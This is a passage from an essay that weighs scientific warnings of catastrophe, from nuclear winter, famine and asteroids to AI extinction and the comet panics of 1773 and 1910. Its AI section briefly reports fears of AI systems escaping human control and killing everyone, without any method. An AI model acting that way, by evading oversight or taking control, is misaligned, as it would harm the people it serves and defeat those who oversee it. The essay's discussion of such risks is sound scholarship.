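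Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, called Carl Sagan, who had warned of nuclear winter, a "propagandizer". Teller said there was too much uncertainty to know whether the world would cool, though he did not deny that it might. Larger studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme freezing but still found severe cooling after a war between the superpowers. In 1991 Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt harvests across southern Asia, but the smoke stayed low and its effects were regional, which hurt his credibility. By then the Cold War was ending and research on nuclear winter had nearly stopped.

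Climate scientists revived the warning of nuclear winter in 2007, when they modelled a war between India and Pakistan. In many studies of nuclear winter, such a war puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and an American–Russian war puts 150 million tonnes there. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after the larger war could kill more than five billion people. But a team at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, found that a war between India and Pakistan would have a negligible effect on the climate, because little soot would reach the stratosphere.

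According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, most researchers accept that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. This is now the main point of dispute, and a model that begins with the soot already in place cannot settle it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, estimates that damage to the ozone layer after an India–Pakistan war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, but it assumes the usual 5 million tonnes of soot.

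Wildfires offer a partial test of the nuclear winter theory. Landau-Taylor counts smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 as evidence against it because the smoke disappeared from the stratosphere sooner than models had predicted. It did, but sunlight also warmed the smoke and made it rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres, the process Sagan's team relied on.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, ran no models of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. Its largest scenario uses 2,000. It lists fires and their emissions among the least certain steps in predicting the effects, partly because nobody knows how well a modern city would burn. Nuclear winter therefore remains a plausible catastrophic risk of very uncertain size. Sagan's suggestion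 that it could cause extinction has much less support.

Ross thinks the disagreement follows employers, with scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally finding severe cooling and those at the weapons laboratories questioning it. The laboratories do have an interest in the answer, since a war that starved its own winner would undermine the case for striking first. But the pattern has exceptions. Los Alamos and Livermore, both weapons laboratories, each studied a regional war, and Scouras and colleagues single out only the Los Alamos study as finding negligible effects. The people who built the bomb were also divided, with Szilard raising the alarm and Teller resisting it.

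### Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*

The biologist Paul Ehrlich was the lead author of a companion paper to the nuclear winter study, on how the cold and dark would affect living things. He was already famous for another warning, *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. The book predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. A later edition extended the prediction of starvation to the 1980s. The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared many times on *The Tonight Show*, one of the most popular programmes in America.

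Three of his predictions clearly failed:

- Famines in the 1970s and 1980s killed millions of people, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia among other places, but nothing like hundreds of millions.
- The world's death rate fell.
- India, which he had thought might never be able to feed itself, was growing enough grain for its own needs by the late 1970s.

New varieties of wheat and rice, along with fertiliser and irrigation, had raised harvests faster than the population grew. Ehrlich knew about the new seeds when he wrote, but doubted that they would do enough in time. He also lost a well-known bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon wagered that the prices of five metals would not rise over the next ten years after inflation. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. (This was partly luck, since Ehrlich would have won the bet over many other ten-year periods.)

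Some of what governments did about population was worse than doing nothing. In 1976 India sterilised about six million men, many of them under pressure or by force. India had begun its population programme in 1952, long before Ehrlich's book, but he had suggested that compulsion might be necessary.

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources, so that growth in one affected the others. More factories, for instance, used up the best ores, so industry had to devote more of its output to getting the next ton. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how people behaved, population and industry grew into the twenty-first century and then collapsed before 2100. Some runs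 with stricter birth control and less pollution avoided collapse.

The book included a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. Critics often cite its dates for gold (1981) and oil (1992) as predictions that the world would run out. The authors knew that miners would find more, so another column assumed five times the known reserves. Even that column had gold running out in 2001 and oil in 2022, and companies still extract both. These figures failed as forecasts because companies found more than the table allowed for and consumption grew more slowly. Chromium, which Landau-Taylor lists among the materials that were supposed to run out, is a weaker example, because the table gave it 95 years on known reserves alone.

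*The Limits to Growth* (1972) centrally claimed that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if it carried on unchanged. That period ends in 2072, so the claim has not yet failed. Graham Turner in 2008 and Gaya Herrington in 2021 compared the book's computer model with what had happened since, and found that the world was fairly closely following some of the model runs that end in collapse or decline. This is weak support for the claim, because runs that end in collapse and runs that end well look much alike until about 2020.

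Landau-Taylor thinks the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem, but he also says that most wealthy countries made the necessary equipment compulsory in the 1970s, so industry did not act on its own. Forecasts that assume nobody will act are difficult to judge once somebody has acted. This is little defence for Ehrlich, because he had said that hundreds of millions would die whatever anyone did.

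### From the dinosaurs to DART

The warning about future asteroid impacts was a by-product of research into the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980, when few scientists thought an asteroid had killed them, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published measurements of a thin layer of clay laid down at the time of the extinction. At Gubbio in Italy, the clay contained about thirty times as much iridium as the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. From the amount of iridium, the team calculated that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth, and they blamed its dust for the extinction. In 1991 geologists identified the buried crater at Chicxulub as the impact site. The impact is still the leading explanation, though some specialists think huge volcanic eruptions in India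 contributed.

Astronomers soon saw something similar happen on Jupiter. In March 1993 Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces and was orbiting the planet. In July 1994 more than twenty fragments hit Jupiter over a week, while astronomers around the world watched through telescopes. Some fragments left dark marks as wide as the Earth. Four years later two Hollywood films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, showed tens of millions of people the same thing happening on Earth.

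In May 1998, between the releases of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, NASA promised Congress that it would find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. A NASA committee had proposed such a search in 1992, before anyone had seen Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9. The comet probably did more than the films to prompt the search, since Congress asked for a plan while the comet's fragments were striking Jupiter. Astronomers reached the target around 2010, a little late, and found no asteroids that size on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. Congress also set a target of finding 90% of asteroids more than 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found well under half by then.

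NASA then tried to move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres wide, orbits a larger asteroid and posed no danger. The mission aimed to change the time of each orbit by at least 73 seconds, and the crash shortened it by about 32 minutes. The method needs years of notice, and an asteroid the size of the one that hit Chicxulub would have about 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. Even so, no other warning in this history has led to such a complete response. It helped that the search was cheap, that no industry stood to lose and that astronomers could count what they had found.

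### Supervolcanoes

Few people outside geology had heard the word "supervolcano" before February 2000, when the BBC series *Horizon* broadcast a documentary with that title about the volcano under Yellowstone National Park. A drama about an eruption there followed in 2005, and the film *2012* also showed Yellowstone erupting. The geology was broadly sound, because Yellowstone has had three enormous eruptions, about 2.1 million, 1.3 million and 640,000 years ago. But television treated these dates as a regular cycle, and the idea spread that the next eruption was overdue.

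The US Geological Survey puts the chance of another such eruption at Yellowstone at about 1 in 730,000 a year. It bases this on the two gaps between the three eruptions so far, which average about 730,000 years. Two gaps are very little evidence, as the Survey points out, and volcanoes don't erupt on a timetable. Even if Yellowstone did, the next such eruption would still be some 90,000 years away. The Survey considers a lava flow or an explosion of hot water much more likely than a supereruption.

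The idea that the Toba eruption had nearly wiped out humanity gave the warning its human interest. Volcanologists had proposed in the early 1990s that the eruption caused a "volcanic winter". In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked this to genetic evidence that all living people descend from a small population, perhaps a few thousand breeding adults, and argued that the cold had killed almost everyone else.

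The archaeology did not support him. In 2007 Michael Petraglia and colleagues reported that stone tools from above the Toba ash at Jwalapuram, in southern India, were much like those from below it. Mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi showed no sign of a severe cooling in East Africa. In 2018 another team found microscopic glass from Toba at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, where people seem to have thrived through the eruption. Geneticists have another explanation for the small population, which is that each small group that left to settle somewhere new carried only part of human genetic variety with it.

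The practical response was modest. The Geological Survey, the national park and the University of Utah set up the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory in 2001 to monitor earthquakes and ground movement. Nobody can prevent an eruption, so viewers frightened by the documentary could do little except learn how unlikely one was.

### Artificial intelligence

People who worked with computers gave some of the earliest warnings about AI. In a 1965 essay, the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, described a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since those tasks include designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.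 The essay opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine soon, so Good did not mean it as an alarm.

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, meant to raise the alarm with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves. Kloor's *Apocalypse Suckers* quotes *Scientific American*'s summary of one of Joy's fears, that runaway "nanobots could consume everything on earth". Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, but hardly any did. The self-copying nanobots have not appeared, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made that fear famous, said in 2004 that useful nanotechnology did not need machines that copy themselves.

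On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no mechanism, date or probability, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Governments noticed this warning. That November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Some governments set up institutes to test new systems. The response didn't last everywhere. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the Trump administration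 had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety.

More warnings came from inside the industry in 2026. In January Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay arguing that humanity would soon have enormous power and might lack the maturity to use it. He worried about biological weapons, AI systems that escape control, and governments that use AI to dominate their citizens. He also warned against thinking about these dangers in a quasi-religious way. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and several other crises at once. Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely, kept warning that people were not taking the danger seriously enough.

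These people know more about the technology than most outsiders, but their positions give different reasons to treat their warnings with caution. An executive who says his product could end the world is also saying how powerful it is, and he might benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But he also invites regulation and frightens some of his customers. A researcher who resigns has less to gain from advertising the product, although someone who leaves over safety is not a typical employee. Hinton no longer works for a company that sells AI, but he sees less of the laboratories' latest work. None of this shows whether their warnings are right. AI has not caused an existential catastrophe, but the 2023 statement gives no date, so that is little evidence for or against it.

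A better test of builders' sincerity may be whether they stop. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a December 2024 warning about "mirror life", bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such bacteria might escape the normal checks on growth and spread through every ecosystem. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists behind the warning, had been trying to build a mirror cell but abandoned the project. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement kept building more powerful systems. Amodei says he does so because others would build them anyway, with less care. Bethe had faced a similar choice over the hydrogen bomb. He publicly opposed it in 1950, then returned to Los Alamos to help build it.

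## The argument over whether scientists have become prophets of doom

In 1983 the political scientist Michael Barkun described two groups of Americans who were predicting the end of the world. One consisted of Protestants who saw current events as the fulfilment of biblical prophecy, a movement then known as the "New Apocalypticism". The other, newer group consisted largely of academics, who wrote for officials, business leaders and journalists and relied on computer models rather than Bible verses. Wojcik (1997), in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, notes that Barkun traced the influential academic forecasts to the early 1970s, when Barry Commoner's *The Closing Circle* and *The Limits to Growth* came out. Pielke's 2023 essay *The New Apocalypticism* quotes Barkun at length but applies the phrase to climate campaigners, though Barkun used it for the religious group.

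Barkun thought the academics knew they were using religious motifs but explained disasters differently from believers. A believer takes a disaster as a sign of what God has already decided, whereas the academics think human actions cause it, so people might prevent it by acting differently. This makes the secular version more hopeful in principle, though the danger never quite goes away because someone could always act wickedly or carelessly. It also gives people somebody to blame, either a powerful few or the victims themselves, who should have behaved more wisely.

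### Did science borrow from prophecy?

The historian Lisa Vox thinks religious and scientific ideas of the apocalypse grew up side by side. Her doctoral dissertation, *The Death Wish of Humanity* (Vox, 2010), traces both in the United States from the late nineteenth century. The religious version was dispensational premillennialism, the teaching that Christ will return before his thousand-year reign. In *Secular vs. Scientific Apocalypticism*, Vox finds the first hints of the scientific version in novels such as Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871), in which another species threatens to displace humans. After 1945, followers of both worried about nuclear war and environmental destruction, and evangelicals used research on nuclear weapons to interpret Revelation. According to *Existential Threats*, Reading Religion's review of her later book of that name, Vox concludes that science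 "did not necessarily produce different, more realistic, or more rational responses".

That conclusion goes well beyond what the history supports. Mark Wolverton, who reviewed the book for Undark (2018), accepts the parallels but doesn't think they show that religious doctrine shaped the science. Preachers and physicists could both have started talking about nuclear war because the United States had dropped two nuclear bombs. Evangelicals also quoted scientists, which is evidence that they borrowed from science.

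*The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of the book *Apocalypse without God*, finds a logical mistake in many arguments of this kind. They infer from a text's images of catastrophe that it drew on religious prophecy, but such images could also come from accounts of war. The chapter is about political thought, and one of its examples is two scholars who saw an allusion to the Book of Revelation in George W. Bush's remark that terrorists might hide in caves. It proposes limiting the study of secular apocalyptic thought to writers who explicitly mention religious prophecies of the end. It also repeats the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's 1966 complaint that critics use such comparisons to make modern ideas look illegitimate.

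In *The Apocalyptic Mind* (2008), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky says that forecasts of climate disaster have the same structure as the story of Noah's Flood, in which human wickedness (materialism, in the modern version) brings on the catastrophe. They do, but that doesn't make them false. A doctor's warning to a smoker has the same structure, and smoking does cause cancer. Skidelsky accepts that the climate is changing. His better point is that some scientists have presented uncertain claims as facts and treated dissent as heresy, which would be bad science even without the religious parallel.

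Critics of scientific doom also disagree about what it has in common with religion. In MercatorNet's *Waging war on catastrophism*, the sociologist Frank Furedi was asked whether the climate protesters of Extinction Rebellion were fundamentalist Christians in disguise. He said no, because Christians expect something better after the apocalypse, while the protesters expect "just an end". Wojcik draws the same contrast for secular doom in general since 1945. If they are right, scientists have taken over the role of prophets without promising anything better after the end, which fits Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction.

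In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy agrees that people enjoy stories of doom, and thinks this is a reason to be careful about believing them. But he says people who merely enjoy a story tend to accept weak evidence for it and don't act on it. For example, few of those who expected the world to end in 2012, when the Mayan calendar reset, seem to have taken out large loans, even though they would never have had to repay them. Climate scientists, however, collect their evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some have acted on their fears by deciding not to have children. The public's fascination with doom therefore does little to explain why these scientists predict it. Levy acknowledges that religious sects have had sincere believers too, so the quality of the evidence matters more than the behaviour. He thinks it is probably too soon to say whether experts who fear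 AI are responding to good evidence.

### What newspapers call apocalyptic

Star, who studies ancient apocalypses, and Bleich, who studies press coverage, write in The Conversation that they collected every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to the end of 2023. They removed articles centred on religion or entertainment. Of the rest, 9,380 mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

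Nuclear war was the most common subject until the end of the Cold War. By the 1990s, climate change and disease had both overtaken it, with roughly equal numbers of articles, and climate change led in the 2000s and 2010s. With the arrival of COVID-19, the first four years of the 2020s produced almost three times as many articles on disease as all of the 2010s. AI hardly appeared before 2016, but in 2023 it passed nuclear war for the first time.

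These counts cannot show that scientific fears have replaced religious ones, because Star and Bleich removed the religious articles before counting. The counts also don't show how often the word came from a scientist. The rise in articles on disease followed an actual pandemic. The rise in articles on AI followed both the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction, so the counts can't separate the effects of the two. Star and Bleich treat the coverage as a guide to public concern, citing research which found that the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. That research was mainly about policy, but if it also holds for doom, journalists were partly following fears their readers already had.

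### Fatalism

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the greatest danger of warnings of doom is that reasonable people will give up. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that people who believe humanity is finished have no reason to use less fossil fuel or to press governments about nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim "so we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". But that statement combines a forecast with a decision, and someone who accepted only the forecast might still have agreed. The survey also doesn't show what made respondents pessimistic.

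Wojcik gives the example of fallout shelters, which many Americans bought or built around 1960, encouraged by the government and magazines. Then they learned that missiles could destroy a city within half an hour, and later that a nuclear winter might follow. Wojcik thinks resignation became the most common response. But people who give up on shelters can still try to prevent a war, and realising they can't hide from the bomb may give them more reason to campaign against it.

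People's beliefs about what will cause the end of the world seem to matter, as Barkun's distinction would suggest. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought humans were causing the world to end soon supported more extreme action against global threats, while those who thought God controlled the end supported less. Neither result shows how warnings affect the people who hear them.

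### Diverted attention

Pinker also argues that people have a limited supply of money, brainpower and anxiety. He considers climate change and nuclear war real dangers, and worries that adding exotic ones to the list, such as an AI takeover, makes the real ones seem less urgent. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, so a disaster from a vivid film can seem as likely as a well-documented hazard.

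Furedi (2007), in *In 2008, let us challenge the Politics of Apocalypse*, treats climate change as a distraction. He complains that people were discussing how to make capitalism green when they should have been discussing the credit crunch. His example was a good one, since within a year the crunch had become the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. But he gives no evidence that anybody neglected the mortgage market because they were thinking about climate change.

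In Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, the physicist Tony Rothman describes lawsuits claiming that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create black holes that would swallow the Earth. He says the lawsuits cost millions of dollars and took up scientists' time, and he thinks this sort of panic draws attention away from securing nuclear power plants and making biological research safer. He mostly blames amateur prophets and the journalists who give them a platform, and in his account the physicists were trying to calm people down.

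Amelia Urry, a historian of science, raises a similar worry. In Magdalene College's *The (Many) End(s) of History*, she points out that while American and European scientists in the 1970s worried that a cooling climate might cause famines, real famines were killing people in North Africa and South Asia, and American market policies made them worse. She doesn't claim that the speculation caused the neglect.

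These writers all assume that concern about one danger reduces people's concern about others. Concern could also spread, as when someone who starts worrying about nuclear war goes on to join a climate campaign. Researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings of extinction from AI distract people from its present harms.

### False alarms and loss of trust

Finally, the critics say that scientists exaggerate, and that the public stops trusting them when the disaster doesn't happen. Furedi (2005), in *Be afraid, be very afraid... no, don't*, calls academics who do this "fear entrepreneurs". He cites a report in which British geologists said that a super-eruption was five to ten times as likely as an equally damaging asteroid impact, and asked for more research money. The geologists stood to benefit from this finding, but their comparison still looks reasonable. Current estimates are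 that an eruption the size of Toba is two to 200 times as likely as an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre across.

Furedi also quotes the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who told the magazine *Discover* that scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Furedi takes this as a defence of distorting the evidence. He leaves out the end, where Schneider says that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and adds, "I hope that means being both." Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* calls the version that critics usually quote a gross misquotation. In a reply published by the American Physical Society, Schneider complained that people with vested interests kept cutting the quotation short. The full passage describes a temptation that Schneider thought was real, but it doesn't recommend giving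 in to it.

Some people instead accuse climate scientists of playing down the worst cases. RealClimate, a climate science blog, discusses the argument that they do this because they think the public will act only if it has hope. Like exaggeration, this would put influencing the public ahead of reporting the evidence accurately, and people who found out might trust scientists less.

Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay explains how a careful argument can turn into a false alarm. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions but stating them openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the picture without the assumptions. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest,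 though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, later needed a note explaining that 2027 was only its researchers' most likely year for human-level AI and that their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2032.

This is a plausible account of how caveats disappear, but Landau-Taylor offers no polls to show that fears last for twenty or thirty years, or that people who lose interest in one warning trust the next one less. He also concedes that the failure of the vivid version may be little evidence against the careful one. He still blames scientists for lending their authority to the popular version, and Ehrlich's many television appearances are a fair example.

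False alarms can do harm even when people believe them. Skidelsky feared that the world might wreck its economies to avoid an imaginary climate catastrophe. Pinker's examples are the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which he attributes to alarm over a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both were serious overreactions, but the alarms came mainly from politicians and intelligence agencies, so these examples are weak evidence against scientists.

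### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm, because the disaster never happens. Secular warnings are especially prone to this because, as Barkun saw, the people who issue them usually say that timely action could avert the end.

The ozone layer is the best example. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Pinker counts this as a problem the world dealt with. Landau-Taylor credits industry with replacing the gases, but the treaty obliged it to. Because the damage had already begun, there is evidence besides the chemists'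 prediction that the danger was real.

The Y2K bug is a much harder case. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 1900 and crash. Organisations spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker thinks the repairs were mostly unnecessary because many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble either. Rothman calls the scare a con, "or at least a serious mistake". Pinker puts the worldwide cost at 100 billion dollars, while Rothman puts it at 300 billion for the United States alone.

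Countries that did little to repair their software are the right comparison, but an imperfect one, because they may have depended less on computers or used software that a supplier had already repaired for its richer customers. Pinker's evidence suggests that the predictions of falling planes and melting reactors were wildly exaggerated. It doesn't show how many less dramatic failures the repairs prevented, such as errors in payrolls or pensions.

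Forecasters can abuse the excuse that their warning prevented the disaster. Pielke says people have credited alarm about overpopulation with saving billions from starvation, which he thinks is bad history. He expects climate campaigners to make a similar claim if emissions fall. The excuse is most convincing when the forecaster said beforehand what would prevent the disaster, and people did it because of the warning.

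A warning can also help cause the danger it describes. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that superhuman AI will kill everyone by default. Landau-Taylor claims that Yudkowsky inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found the companies now trying to build it.

### "Every past prediction failed, so this one will"

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists predicted catastrophes that never happened, including the population bomb and peak oil, and dismisses fears of extinction from AI. This argument is much more convincing for some predictions than for others.

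Suppose a sceptic collects twenty failed predictions in two lists. The famine list has ten predictions that hundreds of millions of people would starve by a certain date, and the extinction list has ten that some hazard would kill everyone. The sceptic wants to know whether these dangers were real, each with a 20% chance of happening as predicted, or mostly imaginary, each with a 1% chance.

If each of the ten predicted famines had a 20% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen was only about 11% (0.8^10). If each had a 1% chance, it was about 90%. This outcome is therefore about eight times as likely if the forecasters were exaggerating, which is a good reason to trust them less. The test is fair because a famine would have left survivors to record it.

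The ten failures on the extinction list are weak evidence about the odds of extinction, because only survivors can check the list. If each predicted extinction had a 20% chance of happening, humanity would probably have died out before the end of the list. Yet anyone still alive to check would find ten failures, just as they would if the dangers had been imaginary.

Some philosophers would object that being alive is itself evidence, since it would have taken much more luck to survive ten real dangers than ten imaginary ones. They would say the sceptic should learn the same thing from both lists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues relied on humanity's survival to estimate the risk from natural causes, and argued that this bias was unlikely to affect their result. But they had hundreds of thousands of years of survival to work with. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, far too short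 a time to rule out a risk as large as Ord's 1 in 6 per century.

Most real warnings of extinction also differ from those on the sceptic's list because they haven't failed. Sagan described what might follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Ord thinks humanity will probably survive the century, so a century without catastrophe would not prove him wrong.

Failed predictions of survivable disasters do count against forecasters, but mainly against the ones who made them. After Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation failed, readers had reason to doubt his next one. They had less reason to doubt other scientists because, as Levy points out, Ehrlich convinced relatively few experts. Levy also notes that most 1970s papers on future climate predicted warming, though sceptics like to cite the ice age that scientists supposedly predicted in that decade.

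Some warnings that sceptics count as failures were also partly right. CSIS includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure covers only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The warning may have been too high, but a deadly pandemic did arrive within months. Landau-Taylor is right that interwar fears that another war would destroy civilisation were mistaken, but by his own estimate the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, and he credits some forecasters with foreseeing the bombing of cities. Harper, who thinks that panics about extinction keep recurring, says this doesn't mean that today's fears have no basis.

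Urry, of Magdalene College, cites the Indigenous scholar Kyle Whyte, who says the end has already happened for peoples who have lived through genocide, forced removal and the destruction of their land. Their way of life ended violently, and the survivors had to carry on. These were not existential catastrophes for humanity as a whole, but they belong on the list of survivable disasters, and a sceptic who says that the world has never ended is leaving them out.

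## Public alarms over comets, colliders, calendars, volcanoes and asteroids

Arguments about false alarms often cite the same few panics. For several of them, the scientists' statements survive, so it is possible to check whether people feared what the scientists had predicted. It is much harder to check how many people were afraid, because most accounts come from newspapers, which could sell more copies by reporting a panic.

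### Lalande's comet, 1773

Jérôme de Lalande, a leading French astronomer, was due to read a paper on comets to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 21 April 1773, but the session ran out of time and he told friends about some of his results instead. *Un astronome dans le débat public* (Gleizes, 2014) quotes a Swiss journal's report that people who knew no astronomy repeated the results in a hundred different versions, and that Parisians had soon fixed the day on which the world would be under water.

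Lalande had only worked out that the pull of the planets can change a comet's orbit, so a comet might one day cross the Earth's path. Of about sixty known comets, he thought eight had orbits that might allow this. The rumour gave the date as 20 or 21 May and had no basis in his paper, according to *Comets Which Have Approached Nearest to the Earth*, a chapter from an 1877 book. But according to a biographical account quoted in a bookseller's note on ABAA, a website for antiquarian booksellers, Lalande knew that a collision was extremely unlikely and failed to emphasise it.

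He tried to calm people by publishing the paper as a pamphlet. Its title, which means "Reflections on the comets that can approach the Earth", probably did little to reassure them. One periodical answered that God's wisdom kept comets out of the way. Voltaire mocked both the Parisians who had told him the end was coming in May and astronomers who announced things they couldn't prove.

The Swiss journal followed its account with plainly invented letters from readers, including one from a man who proposed to survive the flood by holding his breath. Gleizes thinks the press probably exaggerated the panic. There must have been some fear, or Lalande would have had no reason to print a denial, although his critics thought he would do anything for publicity. In 1788 the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier blamed the whole disturbance on the pamphlet Lalande had published to stop it.

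### Halley's comet, 1910

Astronomers expected the Earth to pass through the tail of Halley's comet in May 1910. In November 1909 Camille Flammarion, a French astronomer and very popular writer, discussed the possible effects in the Paris edition of the *New York Herald*. According to Distillations' *The Comet Panic of 1910, Revisited*, he first explained that the tail was far thinner than a cloud and would almost certainly do nothing. He then speculated that hydrogen in the tail might combine with the oxygen in the air and suffocate everyone, or that the air might lose nitrogen and humanity would die "in a paroxysm of joy and delirium". He finished by reassuring readers that the Earth would go through the tail like a locomotive through fog.

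On 7 February 1910, astronomers at the Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin announced that they had detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas related to cyanide, in the tail of Halley's comet. This was not very surprising, since astronomers had recently found it in another comet. According to The Conversation's *Halley's comet, Covid-19 and the history of miracle anti-comet remedies*, scientists expected any cyanogen to break down harmlessly in the upper atmosphere. But when *The New York Times* asked Flammarion about it, he said the gas could "possibly snuff out all life on the planet". The newspaper also quoted astronomers who disagreed, under the headline "Comet's Poisonous Tail".

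Distillations holds Flammarion and other careless scientists responsible for the panic. The Conversation blames newspapers that repeated his frightening claims without his caveats, as does the publisher's summary of *Comet Madness* (Woodslane), Richard Goodrich's history of the episode. The newspapers quoted in Readex's *All Human Life on Our Planet Will Then Be Snuffed Out* (2024) show the caveats disappearing. In January, a Boston newspaper reported that Flammarion thought poisoning "not probable". In February, a Californian report had him suggesting that cyanogen "may possibly" destroy all life. By April, an Idaho report had him saying that it would. Readex thinks he had hardened his position, but it is just as likely that someone cut the word "possibly" as the story travelled from Paris to Idaho Falls. Either way, Flammarion shares the blame, because he kept giving reporters new scenarios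 for human extinction.

Recorded reactions ranged from terror to celebration. People sealed their keyholes, lowered themselves into wells and bought "comet pills" made of sugar and quinine. Tens of thousands prayed in St Peter's Square. A Brooklyn hostess invited thirteen guests to a comet party, and many Parisians danced all night. Emerson's *Comet Lore* (1910) included chapters on "Our Peril from Collision with the Comet" and "The End of the World".

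Many of the most alarming reports about Halley's Comet described distant events that few readers could have checked. A Cleveland newspaper reported that thousands of miners in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, had refused to work, and a New Jersey newspaper described a sect of 300 people barricaded in a cave near Atlanta. *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026) reports that local newspapers in New Zealand carried brief items about suicides in Hungary and Germany.

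One of the few reports that include numbers describes a Los Angeles broker who offered to pay $500 to the family of anyone the comet killed. At least 50 people paid him 25 cents a week. The city had about 319,000 residents, so 50 customers would be roughly one in 6,400. Even these customers may not have expected the world to end, since nobody would have been left to collect the money.

*The Fear of Halley's Comet Visit in 1910* (2024) also connects the panic with a drawing of a comet above a tomb, deep in a cave in Puerto Rico. The paper uses the 1910 census to trace the signature to Fernando Colón-Vásquez, who was 15. His brother signed a similar drawing nearby. The researchers suspect that the family hid there from the gas, because getting there took a walk of at least two hours through thorny country, ending in a long crawl. But the drawing is dated 23 May, four days after the Earth was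 supposed to have crossed the tail. The family may have stayed underground to be safe, or the boys may have gone exploring once the danger was over. The comet clearly made an impression on them, but the drawing can't show that they were hiding from it.

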